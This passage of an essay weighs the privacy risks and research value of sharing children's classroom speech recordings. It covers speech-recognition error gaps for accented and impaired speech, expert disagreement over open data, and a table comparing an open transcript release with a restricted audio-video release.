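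An invented example shows how the two losses combine. Suppose that 20% of pupils speak another language at home. Of these pupils' families, 35% return the consent form, compared with 60% of other families. Software produces a usable transcript of 70% of these pupils' speech, compared with 85% for other pupils. If all pupils talk equally often, those who speak another language at home provide about 11% of the usable speech, although they make up 20% of the class.

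The measured evidence on accents comes mostly from adults. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which commercial recognisers averaged a 35% error rate for African American speakers and 19% for white speakers. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* suggests that accent gaps are probably larger among children, whose pronunciation is still developing, but calls for more research. Speech impairments also cause errors, which *Evaluating Speech to Text for Children with Speech Impairment* found to be substantial in all three recognisers it tested.

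*Challenges and Feasibility of Automatic Speech Recognition for Modeling Student Collaborative Discourse* provides some evidence on the other side. It reports a test of three recognisers on noisy classroom speech, in which differences between pupils and between recording sessions explained less than 5% of the variation in error rates. That is reassuring about the pupils in the study, but it can't rule out a large gap in error rates for a group with few or no members in the sample.

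The errors in that study were mostly missing words. A reader can notice a wrong word if it looks odd, but nothing in the transcript shows that a word is missing. If a recogniser drops most of what Maya says, a feedback tool will count her as a quiet pupil. It may also report that nobody built on her idea, when her teacher did. SciPy's summary of a DrivenData conference talk, *Horton hears a word* (2026), warns of more direct harm, such as a reading test that gives a child the wrong score because the software transcribed her words incorrectly.

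More open access alone would not add the children missing from a dataset. Flasterstein and colleagues think the most direct way to improve speech recognisers is to collect or label more speech from the groups they handle worst, including younger children and speakers of certain dialects. These children also need the strongest protection. The only Vietnamese speaker in a class adds more to a small dataset than another native English speaker does, but is much easier to identify.

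Researchers also need to know each child's background to check a tool for bias, but these details make children easier to identify. DrivenData has a sensible solution. The training files that Glasheen and Bull describe gave only age bands, but the organisers tested the finished models themselves and published error rates by race, sex, speech disorder and setting. Users can therefore see how well a model works for a group without learning which children belong to it.

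### Disagreements over openness

Liu and colleagues interviewed 22 experts, whose views ranged from putting transcripts on public websites to releasing almost nothing. The interviews can't show how common each view is, because the researchers chose the first experts and then asked them to recommend others. They recruited AI specialists, developers and academic researchers, but not parents or pupils as separate groups.

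Supporters of open data worry that, without wider sharing, companies with private recordings will control the field. SoapBox Labs, which makes a speech recogniser for children aged 2 to 12, describes its technology as proprietary. If only such companies have enough recordings of children's speech, universities can't build alternatives and may struggle to check the companies' claims. Bull calls open datasets, models and benchmarks "digital public goods". Liu and colleagues recall a 2023 meeting at Stanford where researchers, companies and teachers agreed that open education data was among the field's highest priorities.

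But a team can break a company's monopoly by releasing a good model without releasing the recordings, roughly as the speech contest did. Companies can also download open data and give nothing back, so openness doesn't necessarily weaken them. Supporters of open data can answer that a model only does the job it was trained for. A researcher who wants to know why pupils confuse numerators and denominators needs to read what they said. This is a good argument for sharing transcripts, but a much weaker one for publishing children's voices. The plans for Bull's platform, which gives priority to open data, still require user accounts, terms of use or individual approval for some datasets.

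At the other extreme, one expert would release no audio or video, and another advised against releasing even raw transcripts, because nobody can fully guarantee anonymity. Liu and colleagues conclude that a conservative approach is the most prudent. One clear advantage is that researchers can still release withheld data later, whereas they cannot take back data they have already released.

Almost no useful data about people could be shared if a guarantee were required. Withholding data also harms children, though it is harder to see which ones. A six-year-old whose reading test marks her correct answers wrong will never know that better training data might have prevented the error. One AI researcher told Liu and colleagues that the perception of privacy could be a bigger concern than privacy itself. That may be right, but nobody has published a good measurement of how often strangers could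 identify pupils from classroom data, so telling parents that the risk is imaginary would be rash.

Others object to the recording itself. Privacy International asks whether consent is ever enough to justify "unnecessary, invasive, and creepy technologies" in schools. Secure storage does not address this objection, because children are still observed during the lesson and may be less willing to try answers they are unsure of.

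A research study records a few lessons, for a limited time and with permission, while a permanent monitoring system watches everyone indefinitely. That difference shrinks if the research succeeds, because a tool that gives teachers feedback on every lesson needs a microphone in every lesson. Parents who agree to a short study may be helping to build something they would refuse to have in their child's classroom all year.

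Open models could make such tools less intrusive. A school that runs a recogniser on its own computers can delete the audio as soon as it has a transcript, and no company needs to receive the children's voices. One entrant in the speech contest trained a version of Qwen3-ASR on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so many school districts should be able to run such a model. There would still be a microphone in the classroom, and a school would have to show that the feedback justifies it.

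Surveys provide much less evidence about what families think. Van Woudenberg and colleagues surveyed Dutch parents, who were lukewarm about sharing their child's data with other researchers and noticeably less keen on a public repository. The question did not concern classroom recordings or AI, however. Children's own views on sharing such recordings seem largely unstudied. A team could learn a lot by playing pupils a disguised recording of themselves and asking who they would let hear it.

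### Two releases of the same lesson

Suppose a university can share Maya's lesson in either of two ways:

| | Open release | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Transcript with false names and no pupil records | Original sound and video, linked to test scores |
| Users | Anyone, including students, freelancers and companies | Approved researchers with a contract and ethics approval, on a secure server |
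| Research possible | How teachers ask questions, how pupils explain fractions, models that label classroom talk | The same, plus speech recognition, accents, gestures and links between talk and test scores |
| Likeliest failure | A missed name or family story identifies a child | Someone steals a login, or a user recognises a child |
| Harm to a child | A stranger learns what she said in one lesson | A thief has her face, voice and test scores, along with her classmates' |
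| Remedy | Replace the file, but not the copies | End the user's access, but stolen files stay stolen |

The open release is more likely to leak identifying details, because software that removes names usually misses a few and anyone can look for them. Most of these leaks would do little damage, since a stranger can do little with a first name and a wrong answer about fractions. Stories like the one about Maya's father could do more harm, but a person who reads the transcript before release can catch most of them.

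The restricted release should fail less often, but a failure could do far more harm. One theft might expose thousands of children, so the number of children whose recordings are on the server matters as much as its security. The university could store each year's recordings separately and take each set offline when no approved project is using it.

If the university can make only one release at first, it should choose according to what researchers lack. Transcripts of mathematics lessons are already public, so another set would add less than clear recordings of pupils talking in groups, which developers badly need. Those recordings should be kept on the server, but the university could release a speech recogniser trained on them once it had tested whether any of the children's speech can be recovered from the model. People outside universities could then benefit from the recordings without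 having access to them.
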